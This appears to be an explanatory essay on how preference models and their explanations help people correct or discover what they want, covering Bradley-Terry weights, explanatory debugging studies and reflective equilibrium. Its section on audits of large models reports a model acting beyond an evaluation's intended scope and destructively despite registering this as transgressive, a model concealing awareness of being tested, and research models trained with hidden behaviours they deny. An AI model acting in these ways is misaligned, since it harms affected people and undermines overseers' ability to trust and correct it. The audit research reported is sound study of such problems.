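# Using model explanations to help people discover and revise what they actually want

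## What it would mean to learn your own preferences from a model

Many computer systems act on an estimate of what a person wants. Streaming services rank films by how much each viewer will probably like them, mail programs sort messages into folders, and AI companies train chatbots to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Few people write down everything they want from such a system, so its designers estimate it from their behaviour, mostly their choices. Some systems show the estimate to the person it describes, who may correct it, learn something from it, or come away wanting something slightly different.

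A person's objective is what they want a system to achieve or favour, including how it should weigh competing considerations. A stated objective is that objective as the person expresses it in words, rules, weights or criteria. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices or ratings, an idea that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people misreport their preferences and respond to the wording of questions, and that their choices depend on which options were available. Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone wants so that a system can act on it, whether it uses questions, choices or both.

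### How choices become weights

The standard tool for getting from choices to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a formal treatment by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each option has a number, its utility. The probability that a person chooses option A over option B is the logistic function of the difference between the two utilities:

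P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = utility of A − utility of B

When the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73% and a difference of 2 to 88%, so a wider gap makes the choice more reliable but never certain. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 10 to every utility would not change any prediction, and a single utility has no meaning on its own. Economists use the same formula and call it binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

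Suppose a rental website shows someone pairs of flats and records which of each pair they prefer. Its model uses two features, the monthly rent and the length of the commute, and a flat's utility is a weighted sum of them. After enough choices, the fitted weights are 1.0 for each $100 of rent and 1.5 for each 10 minutes of commute, both counting against the flat. If one flat costs $100 more than another but is 10 minutes closer to work, it loses 1.0 on rent and gains 1.5 on commute. Its utility is 0.5 higher, which the formula converts to a 62% chance that the person chooses it.

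The weights come from running the formula backwards. Suppose the person took the nearer flat in 62% of pairs like that one, and in 88% of pairs where the same extra $100 bought 20 minutes instead of 10. Those percentages correspond to utility differences of 0.5 and 2.0. The two kinds of pair differ only by the extra 10 minutes, so 10 minutes must weigh 1.5, and $100 must then weigh 1.0. Real choices are never this neat, so in practice a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Analysts can then judge the fitted model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it correctly predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

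The ratio of the weights is easier for a flat-hunter to interpret than the weights themselves. If 10 minutes have a weight of 1.5 and $100 a month has a weight of 1.0, then 10 minutes are worth $150 a month. *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models* (Daly, Hess and Ortúzar, 2023) gives the general rule for linear models like this one: willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on cost. Transport analysts use this rule to put a value on travel time. The ratio doesn't depend on how consistently the person chooses. Someone with both weights doubled, to 2.0 and 3.0, would still value 10 minutes at $150 a month, but would choose the nearer flat 73% of the time instead of 62%.

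The website's model is a preference model, a statistical model of a person's or a group's choices that predicts which option they will prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the same formula to people's comparisons of two answers to one prompt. As Fang and colleagues describe, a single function, usually a neural network, computes each answer's utility from its text. It can also score answers that nobody has compared. A preference model used to score outputs while training an AI system is called a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this kind of training, treats the formula as an approximation that often works well.

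Modelling preferences as utilities has known limits. Someone who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that no set of utilities can reproduce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number. Treating utility as a weighted sum of attributes is a further simplification. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 100 choices between homes to rent, which varied on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and ran a parallel study with films. They then identified the decision process that best fitted each person's choices. Only 40% of participants gave graded weights to the attributes and added them up. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding on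 a single attribute.

Pooling many people's choices produces a single score that depends on whose comparisons were included and how the analysts combined them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against reading that score as a neutral "human preference". Someone who wants to learn about their own preferences needs a model of their own choices, or at least one that keeps their choices separate from other people's.

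### One number, three replies

The website now displays its result: "10 minutes less commuting is worth $150 a month to you." The flat-hunter is surprised, and would have guessed about $50.

Such a large surprise may not be typical. When Morris and colleagues asked participants how much each attribute had counted, their answers correlated with the fitted weights at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People seem to know a good deal about how they choose, though less in some domains than in others. Some gap between their answers and the fitted weights will be common, and the important thing here is their response to it.

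A person may say that the model has misread them. Perhaps the flats near work also had good light, and light was what they wanted. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a basic weakness of learning from choices, because options usually differ in many ways at once. Its example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wants small classes and the liberal arts, not a name early in the alphabet, but the standard model starts out treating every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. A person who tells the system that it has misread an objective they still hold is correcting the model.

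Or they may accept that the model has read their choices correctly but say that some of those choices were mistakes. Perhaps they went through the listings on evenings when the train had broken down. This is disowning a choice, and economists have good reason to take it seriously. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests, and treat behaviour as a mixture of those interests with error, inattention and impulse. They cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Both sets of figures could reflect what workers wanted only if changing the default had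 greatly increased their desire to save, which is unlikely.

The flat-hunter's remaining reply is to change how much they care about commuting. They accept that 10 minutes did count for $150, work out that this comes to $1,800 a year, and decide that it should count for less from now on. The model was right, and so were the choices at the time, but the flat-hunter has now revised the stated objective.

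Suppose the website has a slider for each weight, and the person drags the commute weight from 1.5 down to 0.5. The more expensive, closer flat now loses 1.0 on rent and gains only 0.5 on commute. The difference becomes −0.5, and the predicted chance of choosing that flat drops from 62% to 38%. Ten minutes of commuting are now worth $50. The system receives the same number in all three cases, whether it misread the person, the person regrets some choices, or the person has changed their mind.

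Yet the right response differs in each case. If the model missed the light, the old choices are still good evidence, and the model needs a feature for light. With only the lower commute weight, its predictions will be wrong for every bright flat near the office. If the choices were mistakes, they should be removed from the data or count for less, because otherwise refitting will pull the commute weight back towards 1.5. The person may also keep making the same mistake, and then the weights that best predict their behaviour are not the ones that serve them. If the person has revised their objective, the old choices reflect what they wanted before the edit and are now out of date. Checking the edited model against the old choices will not show which case applies, because its accuracy on them would normally fall in all three.

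A theoretical result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supports this. It shows that any pattern of behaviour fits any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person pursues them. A tenant who always rents near work may love short commutes, or may hate them and choose badly every time. Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle which is true, since the opposite one can be about as simple. The theorem is about observed behaviour, not edits to a model, but a slider position with no reason attached is ambiguous in much the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring wants from behaviour requires assumptions about the person that observation alone cannot supply, and interpreting the slider requires them too.

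Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether these match their preferences in general. If they don't, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. This works when the system has misread the user or the user regrets what they watched, but it doesn't account for someone who did like musicals until they saw that preference written down. Ashton and Franklin also observe that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave predictably. Asking users for their reasons helps only to the extent that they can tell these possibilities apart.

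### What the person sees, and for what purpose

An explanation here is an account, shown to a person, of which considerations led a model to its output and how much each counted. It is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output, whether or not it describes what the person wants. The $150 is a faithful explanation because it is the ratio of the weights the website really uses, and it stays faithful even if the flat-hunter wanted the light all along.

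The $150 is an explanation by feature weights. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a mail sorter that uses a similar approach. It shows the words behind each prediction, with the more important words in larger type, and lets users adjust their importance. An explanation can also be a rule, such as "leave out anything over 40 minutes away, then take the cheapest", which may suit people who choose by shortcut better than a list of weights.

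A model can state what it infers about a person's preferences in ordinary sentences. In the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model first lists a few considerations for a domain, such as emotional depth or humour for films. After each choice, the person sees what the model would infer about some of these considerations, on a scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them. The person can keep or remove each inference or, in another version, change its level on the scale. Each consideration is tied to a direction in the model's numerical representation of the options, so these answers help determine the fitted weights.

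A large neural network may have no list of factors such as rent and commute to display. Researchers instead look for internal features, which are patterns in the network's activity that match ideas people recognise. Wojtowicz and colleagues list extending their method to these internal states as future work. Researchers don't yet know how faithfully this approach can show a large reward model's reasoning.

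People may use any of these displays for either auditing or elicitation. In an audit, they check the model against an objective they take as already known. If the flat-hunter had settled on $50 beforehand and written it down, then $150 is an error and the model needs fixing. In elicitation, they are still trying to find out the objective, and $150 is a candidate for it. A mismatch with the $50 may then be evidence against the model, the choices or the $50 itself.

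### Three views of what explanations do

On one view, explanations let people who already know what they want correct a model's mistakes about their preferences. Kulesza and colleagues start from this view, with a user who "has a concept in mind" that the system tries to identify.

Learning your preferences from a model could also mean that a model of your judgments shows you preferences you already had but had never spelled out. In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations of a food charity built models of how they thought it should allocate donations. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the exercise also helped expose inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

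On the third, an explanation helps shape the preference the person then reports. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research on framing, question order and choice, and conclude that elicitation "is itself an intervention in preference formation". Lee and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the design of their model-building method may have influenced the beliefs it elicited.

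The views differ first on whether the flat-hunter had any price for 10 minutes before the screen showed one. If they had a price and knew it, the edit to 0.5 corrects the model and should override the choices. If they had a price without knowing it, $150 might be the better guide and the edit might be self-deception. If they had none, the display partly produced the $50, and a different display might have produced a different figure.

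An experiment could test that last possibility. Suppose the website had instead shown $300, a sham explanation that looks genuine but does not come from the person's own data. Someone who already knew what they wanted would still settle on $50. Someone who was recognising a preference they already had should accept $150 but reject $300. If the display shapes the preference, the final figure should rise with the number shown. A fair test also has to account for what researchers call concept evolution, in which seeing more flats changes a person's idea of a good one, even without an explanation. However the flat-hunter arrived at the new weights, somebody still has to decide whether to train a system on those weights or on the earlier choices.

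## The view that explanations serve to correct the model

People often know what they want from a system before the system has learned it. Kulesza and colleagues describe Alice, an engineer whose mail program sorts her messages into folders. She wants a message from her colleague Bob to go to "sports" if it mentions hockey, to "project" if it concerns their current work, and to "Bob" otherwise. The program has too few of Bob's messages to learn this, and by the time it has enough, the hockey season may be over. Alice wants her mail filed correctly and isn't trying to find out anything about herself.

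Correcting a model with labels alone is slow, because a label doesn't include the reason for it. If Alice moves one of Bob's hockey messages to "sports", the program could attribute the move to the topic or to the sender. The flat-hunter's choices were ambiguous in the same way, because the flats near work also had good light. If the program listed the words behind each prediction, Alice would see that it was relying on Bob's name and could remove the name from the list.

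*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes X-ray classifiers that reach high accuracy by relying on background cues that correlate with the diagnosis but have no causal connection to it. Measuring accuracy on similar scans won't reveal this mistake, but an image showing which regions the classifier relied on might. A radiologist who spots the mistake doesn't have to reconsider what the disease looks like.

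Correcting a program also requires someone entitled to say it is wrong. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) argues that when a program learns from one person's behaviour, only that person can judge whether it is correct. If Alice's idea of the right folder changed every time the program showed its reasons, her disagreements with it would not count as errors, because she might settle them either way. It is often reasonable to assume that a user like Alice knows what she wants. The renters in the study by Morris and colleagues, for example, could report fairly accurately how much each attribute had counted.

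### Explanations that people can edit

In explanatory debugging, a program shows the reasons for a prediction and the user corrects the program by editing those reasons. Kulesza and colleagues argue that an explanation should be sound, meaning faithful to the model, and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing important that the model uses, without overwhelming the reader.

Making an explanation easier to read can make it less sound or less complete. Presenting a neural network as if it were a small decision tree is unsound, because the tree is a different model. Showing only the ten most important of 10,000 features is sound but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off by choosing a model simple enough to show almost whole, an option that developers of large models don't have.

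The remaining principles concern the user's reply. An explanation should be actionable, meaning that the user can change the model by changing the explanation itself. Every change should be reversible, since users sometimes make the predictions worse. The program should always honour feedback, because people stop giving it when they think a system is ignoring them. The program should also show the effect of even a small edit.

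The worry about harmful edits came from experience, including a 2010 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which 74 people corrected a program that assigned categories to segments of research transcripts. The researchers built four versions with different displays and compared each with a baseline that learned only from the users' category changes. One version, which added charts of the program's confidence and of how often it used each category, improved accuracy by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. The other three versions produced no significant gain, and many of the users' explanations did more harm than good.

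### How EluciDebug turns an edit into a prediction

EluciDebug, the prototype that Kulesza and colleagues tested in 2015, looks like an ordinary mail program with two topic folders. Behind it is a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which works by counting words. For each folder, the classifier starts with the folder's share of the training messages. It then multiplies this share by a probability for every relevant word in the new message, and the folder with the larger product wins. The probability of a word in a folder is:

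P(word in folder) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing term, p, is normally 1, which acts as an imaginary extra occurrence of the word. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would make the whole product zero.

For each message, EluciDebug displays the relevant words in a cloud. A word's colour shows which folder it favours, and its size reflects the ratio of its two probabilities. Below the cloud, a bar chart shows the folder sizes, followed by the program's confidence in its prediction. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder for the word's probability. The program starts with only the ten most informative words, because tests showed no gain in accuracy from using up to 50. Users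 can add words, delete them or drag the bars up and down.

Dragging a bar changes p. Suppose each folder holds five training messages, in which the ten words occur 30 times in total. "Goalie" occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Because the sample is small, "playoffs" happens to occur once in hockey and five times in baseball. A new message contains both words once. The user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" up until p increases from 1 to 11.

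| | Baseball | Hockey before the edit | Hockey after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goalie" | (1 + 0) / 40 = 0.025 | (1 + 1) / 40 = 0.05 | (11 + 1) / 50 = 0.24 |
| "playoffs" | (1 + 5) / 40 = 0.15 | (1 + 1) / 40 = 0.05 | (1 + 1) / 50 = 0.04 |
| Product | 0.00375 | 0.0025 | 0.0096 |

The folders are the same size, so their shares cancel out. Before the edit, the probability of hockey is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00375), or 40%, and the message goes to baseball. After the edit, the probability is 72%, and the message goes to hockey. The edit also makes "playoffs" slightly weaker evidence for hockey, although the user didn't change its weight, because the ten extra occurrences of "goalie" enlarge the denominator of its probability.

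An edit like this would normally lose influence as the user labelled more mail. If every hockey count doubled while p stayed at 11, the probability for "goalie" would fall from 0.24 to 13/80, or about 0.16. To honour the user's feedback, EluciDebug increases the smoothing terms in step with the counts, which keeps the probability at 0.24.

The formula also assumes that an edit is evidence about a topic that stays the same. It records the user's drag as ten more sightings of "goalie" in hockey mail. Like the flat-hunter's slider, it does not show whether the user was correcting the program or had changed their mind.

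### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only sort messages into folders. Everyone began with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, taken from old internet discussion groups about hockey and baseball. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

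On average, people in the EluciDebug group added 34.5 words to the program's vocabulary, adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times and deleted 7.4 of the ten words the program had started with. They labelled only 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the other group, but their classifiers finished with a higher average F1 score, 0.85 against 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages the program puts in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that it finds. Each action improved the score by 0.34% on average in the EluciDebug group and by 0.16% in the other.

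They also understood the program better. On a test about the reasons behind its predictions, they scored 52% higher, with 15.8 points out of 24 against 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, which the classifier used because they happened to be in its training messages. People did not learn the effect of folder size from the display, and even the EluciDebug group averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on it. People who understood the program better tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28.

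The advantage reversed when the researchers reanalysed the results using every word in the labelled messages. The group without explanations then averaged 0.94, and the EluciDebug group 0.87. The group without explanations had supplied almost four times as many labels, which a classifier with a large vocabulary could use, but it was never ahead after the same number of actions. Explanations saved effort, but for someone who has plenty of messages and doesn't mind sorting them, plain labelling may produce the more accurate program. Feature editing may also have drawn people away from useful work, since three people in the EluciDebug group labelled nothing.

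The experiment is good evidence that explanations help people reach a target, but it can't show whether explanations change the target, because the researchers assigned it. A message belonged to hockey if someone had posted it to the hockey group, whatever the participant thought. If a participant had decided halfway through that stories about players' salaries should be treated separately, acting on that idea could only have lowered their score. Every deleted word therefore counted as a correction of the model, since participants had no objective of their own to revise.

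### Right answers for the wrong reasons

EluciDebug depends on a classifier that people can read directly. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) extended the approach to classifiers that people can't read and called the result explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, picks an unlabelled example, predicts its label and shows the user which parts of the example mattered most to the prediction. It finds those parts with LIME, an existing tool that varies the example many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's responses. The sum describes the classifier only near that example.

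If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction and the reasons are both right, the user does nothing. The new case is a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons, where the user marks the parts that shouldn't have counted. CAIPI then copies the example several times, scrambling the marked parts and keeping the label. Training on these copies discourages the classifier from relying on those parts.

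Teso and Kersting tried the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with a small patch added to one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Alice's problem. It used small grids of coloured squares that two different rules always labelled the same way. Either the four corners matched and the three middle squares of the top row all differed, or neither was true. Only corrections, and not any number of labels, could show which rule a user had in mind. They pushed one type of classifier towards whichever rule the experimenters chose. A second type hardly responded because it could go on using both rules at once,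 so the usefulness of an accurate correction depends partly on the model.

The users in these experiments were simulated and programmed to give complete, correct feedback. In a separate questionnaire, the researchers told 17 students a rule and showed them a classifier learning it. The predictions were the same each time, but the explanations varied. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the classifier had learned the right rule. When the explanations came to match the rule, 65% did, and when they didn't, 12% did. The explanations helped the students judge the classifier, but the rule they judged it by again came from someone else.

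Later methods have changed how users correct the model. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) review several that penalise a network during training for relying on anything the user has marked as irrelevant. Others show the model's behaviour as rules, so a bank's expert could delete "gender = male" from the conditions for a loan. Some use higher-level concepts instead of pixels. Teso and colleagues find no general method that satisfies all the principles of explanatory debugging.

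This view can treat a change of mind as an error in the model. Teso and colleagues note that when a film recommender displays the features it predicts a viewer likes, the viewer may find some of them wrong, possibly because their interests have changed. That is a fair description when the change came before the explanation, but it leaves out the viewer who liked musicals until they saw the recommender display that preference.

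Real people give less reliable corrections than simulated people do. Pesenti and colleagues asked 713 people to review boxes that an image classifier had supposedly drawn around blurred faces, and to move any that were in the wrong place. In the first of two experiments, the final boxes covered 80% of the face on average when the original box had been right, and 69% when it had been wrong. Whether the classifier's errors came early or late made little difference. People can also find errors in written reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with plain text.

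*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, however, reports a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including wrong ones. In the 2010 transcript study, one participant told Kulesza and colleagues, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." Another said the program's confidence chart helped them decide when they were undecided. The blurred-face task had a definite face to find, but some of the transcript segments had no obvious answer, so people who were unsure had less basis for disagreeing with the program.

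### Audits of large models

AI companies now apply the same basic idea to systems far larger than a mail sorter. Their audits draw on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which reports the tests on that model, describes trying several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, which covers Anthropic's large-scale monitoring of internal activity in transcripts from training.

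*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. One language model is trained to describe a snapshot of another model's internal state, and a third is trained to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original. It doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

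The description doesn't show whether that is a fault. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's constitution for its models, under which a model may notice a test but should behave the same way regardless. By that standard, auditors need to know whether noticing the test changed what the model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the auditors had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more reserved for cases where the internal evidence tied the awareness to a concrete choice. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This comparison is meaningful only if the judge applied that threshold the same way to all four models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is what matters under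 the constitution.

Sometimes the standard is the purpose of a particular test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took "unsanctioned" actions, which Anthropic defines as actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. These actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched internet access on, so going online was not a violation in itself, and only the intended scope separates the permitted actions from the others. Interpretability can add information about how the model arrived at an action. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that such actions are transgressive.

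Researchers can measure how well an audit works only when they already know what it should find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models and made almost no difference on others. In these tests, interpretability tools worked better as a supplement to studying behaviour than as a replacement for it.

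An audit needs a standard fixed in advance because examining a model can change the auditor's view of what counts as a fault. An auditor might enjoy using one of the flattering models, conclude that users want a little flattery after all, and pass it. A company that audits its own product has commercial reasons to reach that sort of conclusion, and a written standard makes the shift visible. Decisions about release also need a standard fixed in advance. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally. Such an evaluation offers little protection if staff decide what counts as failing after they have seen the result.

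### When the standard has gaps

One objection is that a standard covers only what its writers thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a version of this when they gave their investigator the results of a fixed set of 106 test instructions, many of them about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With these results, the investigator caught models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But its successes with models that had a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The researchers could count these misses because they had planted the behaviours, whereas a company auditing a new model has no list of its hidden behaviours to check against.

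The companies acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among its numbered claims, so the company treats the adequacy of its list of dangers as something it has to argue for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Defenders of a fixed standard can answer that auditors should finish the audit, amend the standard openly, and test again. This keeps the model's errors separate from the auditors' changes of mind. The UK institute did something similar with its procedures after the hacking exercise, when it stopped enabling internet access by default. But somebody still has to work out what to add to the standard, and they can't learn that by checking the model against the old one.

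Alice's rule has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover a message from Bob that mentions both the hockey pool and the project. If the program rates the two folders equally likely and shows her the words that favor each one, she can't point to a mistake and has to decide which topic matters more. If she then drags a bar, EluciDebug's formula will still count her decision as extra occurrences of a word.

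## The view that a model of your judgments shows you what you want

Alice could also file Bob's mixed messages one at a time, putting each wherever it seemed to belong. Suppose that after 30 messages she noticed that she had filed those containing a date under "project" and the rest under "sports". She never adopted that rule, but she might recognise it as hers, because she hates missing deadlines. A model fitted to her filing could have shown her the pattern sooner. If explanations reveal preferences, they do it by showing people such patterns in their own judgments.

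People can often judge cases well without being able to state the rule they follow. Most native English speakers would say "a lovely old house" and find "an old lovely house" slightly odd, but few could explain the order. Someone who reads the rule in a grammar book learns something new about a skill they already have. Priorities may work similarly. A renter can know that the commute matters more than the kitchen without having worked out how much extra rent a ten-minute shorter commute is worth.

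### Principles that fit a person's judgments

Moral philosophers use a similar procedure on themselves. John Rawls described it in 1971 as a search for reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with judgments, often about particular cases, and looks for general principles that fit and explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises one of them, and continues until the principles and judgments agree.

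Suppose someone who helps distribute donated food believes that it should go wherever the need is greatest. When a crate of bread comes in, they find that they would rather send it to a shelter five minutes away than to a slightly poorer one 40 minutes away. They can give up that judgment and send the bread to the poorer shelter, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Or they can keep the judgment and change the principle to "the greatest need within a reasonable drive". Either way, they now have a clearer idea of what they want.

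The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgments, which express a person's outlook, from principles, which are candidate representations of that outlook. The distinction also applies to preference models. The flat-hunter's $150 is like a principle, and the flat-hunter is free to reject it.

Rawls counted only considered judgments, which people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Choices that the flat-hunter made in a temper, on evenings when the train had broken down, would fail this test. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgments. Some philosophers object that leaving these out may distort a description of someone's moral sense. For example, a person with far-right commitments may feel a faint pull towards equality, which they could build on if it were counted. Hesitant choices are also useful for fitting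 weights, because two flats that someone can hardly choose between show where rent and commuting balance for them.

A fitted model can only partly show a person what they want. Its weights summarise the person's past choices, and any choices that don't fit count as noise. This is close to what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, in which principles match a person's initial judgments once some irregularities are smoothed out. He preferred a wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may have to revise any of their judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process, but even a modest attempt requires more than a single description of one's own choices.

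Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, worried that a principle might match someone's judgments by accident. He wanted principles to have some support from theories that don't rest on the same judgments. If the flat-hunter wanted light, the rental website's commute weight may match their judgments by accident. Michael DePaul thought that considering enough cases might by itself expose an accidental match, and here a few bright flats far from the office would expose it.

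Reflective equilibrium also allows people to change their minds after seeing an account of their own judgments. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that someone presented with an appealing account of justice "may well revise his judgments to conform to its principles", even if the account doesn't fit his existing judgments exactly. So a change of mind does not by itself prove that the explanation interfered.

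Philosophers disagree about how much a person's judgments can change before the person is no longer discovering views they already had. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, while DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person abandons many of them. Someone who keeps nearly all their earlier judgments after seeing the model has good reason to say that it described their views. But someone who goes through a conversion has changed their objective, so they can hardly claim that the model found the new objective in their old choices.

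### Showing people the weights behind their decisions

Psychologists were fitting weights to individual people's judgments decades before film recommenders existed. Their method, judgment analysis, starts with a set of cases that vary on known features. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* (Hancock, Mason and Murphy, 2012), eight doctors each decided whether 45 patients described on paper might have heart failure. The analysis identified which factors influenced the doctors' diagnoses and showed that junior doctors and consultants tended to use the information in similar ways.

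Judgment analysts often fit two models to the same features, an approach that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* explains, one model predicts a clinician's judgments and the other predicts what actually happened to the patients. Comparing the two breaks the clinician's accuracy into parts, in what psychologists call the lens model equation:

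achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Re measures how well the features predict the outcomes. Rs measures how well the features predict the judgments, and is high when the clinician weights them consistently. G is the agreement between the two models' predictions, and C reflects knowledge that the clinician uses but the models leave out.

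Suppose C is zero, so the second half of the equation disappears. A nurse weighs every symptom exactly as the outcomes warrant, so G is 1, and Re is 0.8. If she applies those weights unevenly and Rs is only 0.7, her achievement is 1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Raising Rs to 0.9 lifts it to 0.72. She has become more accurate just by applying the same priorities more consistently. This is a good reason to expect that seeing one's own weights would help, because most people's judgments vary a little and a record of their usual policy might reduce that variation.

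Psychologists tested this in experiments on cognitive feedback, in which people see an analysis of their judgments and then judge again. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992), Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues asked 133 undergraduates to use a set of cues to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. The students came back a week later, received one of four kinds of feedback or none, and repeated the task. One group received task information, which describes how the cues relate to the number of wins. Another received cognitive information, which describes how the students had used the cues. A third group got both, and a fourth got both plus information on how the two were related.

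Every group that received task information did better than the group with no feedback. The students who saw only their own policies never did better than that group, and adding those policies to the task information didn't improve results further. A 1989 review by Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor had already suggested that task information produced the gains in earlier studies. *Effects of cognitive feedback components* (1994) repeated the baseball experiment with the same result, and found that the format of the feedback made little difference.

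Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, found cognitive information more useful. Their participants estimated the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a large American survey. Participants who saw only their own policies improved little, but those who also saw task information gained more accuracy than any other group. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether cognitive information adds anything to task information, but in all of them it did little or nothing by itself.

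The simple explanation is that a student who learns she relied mostly on batting can't tell whether that was a mistake until she also learns what wins games. Her own preferences have no final standings to check against, so nothing corresponds to Re or G. The baseball results therefore don't rule out that people learn what they want by seeing their weights, but they make it doubtful that the weights alone will change much. People probably need something to compare their weights with, which for preferences could be a rule they have written down or other people's weights.

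The students' ratings of their feedback did not show whether it had helped them. Balzer and colleagues found no differences between the groups in how understandable and helpful students found the feedback, even though some students had improved and others had received feedback with no measurable effect. The same problem is likely to arise for anyone who asks people whether a model taught them something about themselves.

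### A food charity's choices and its rules

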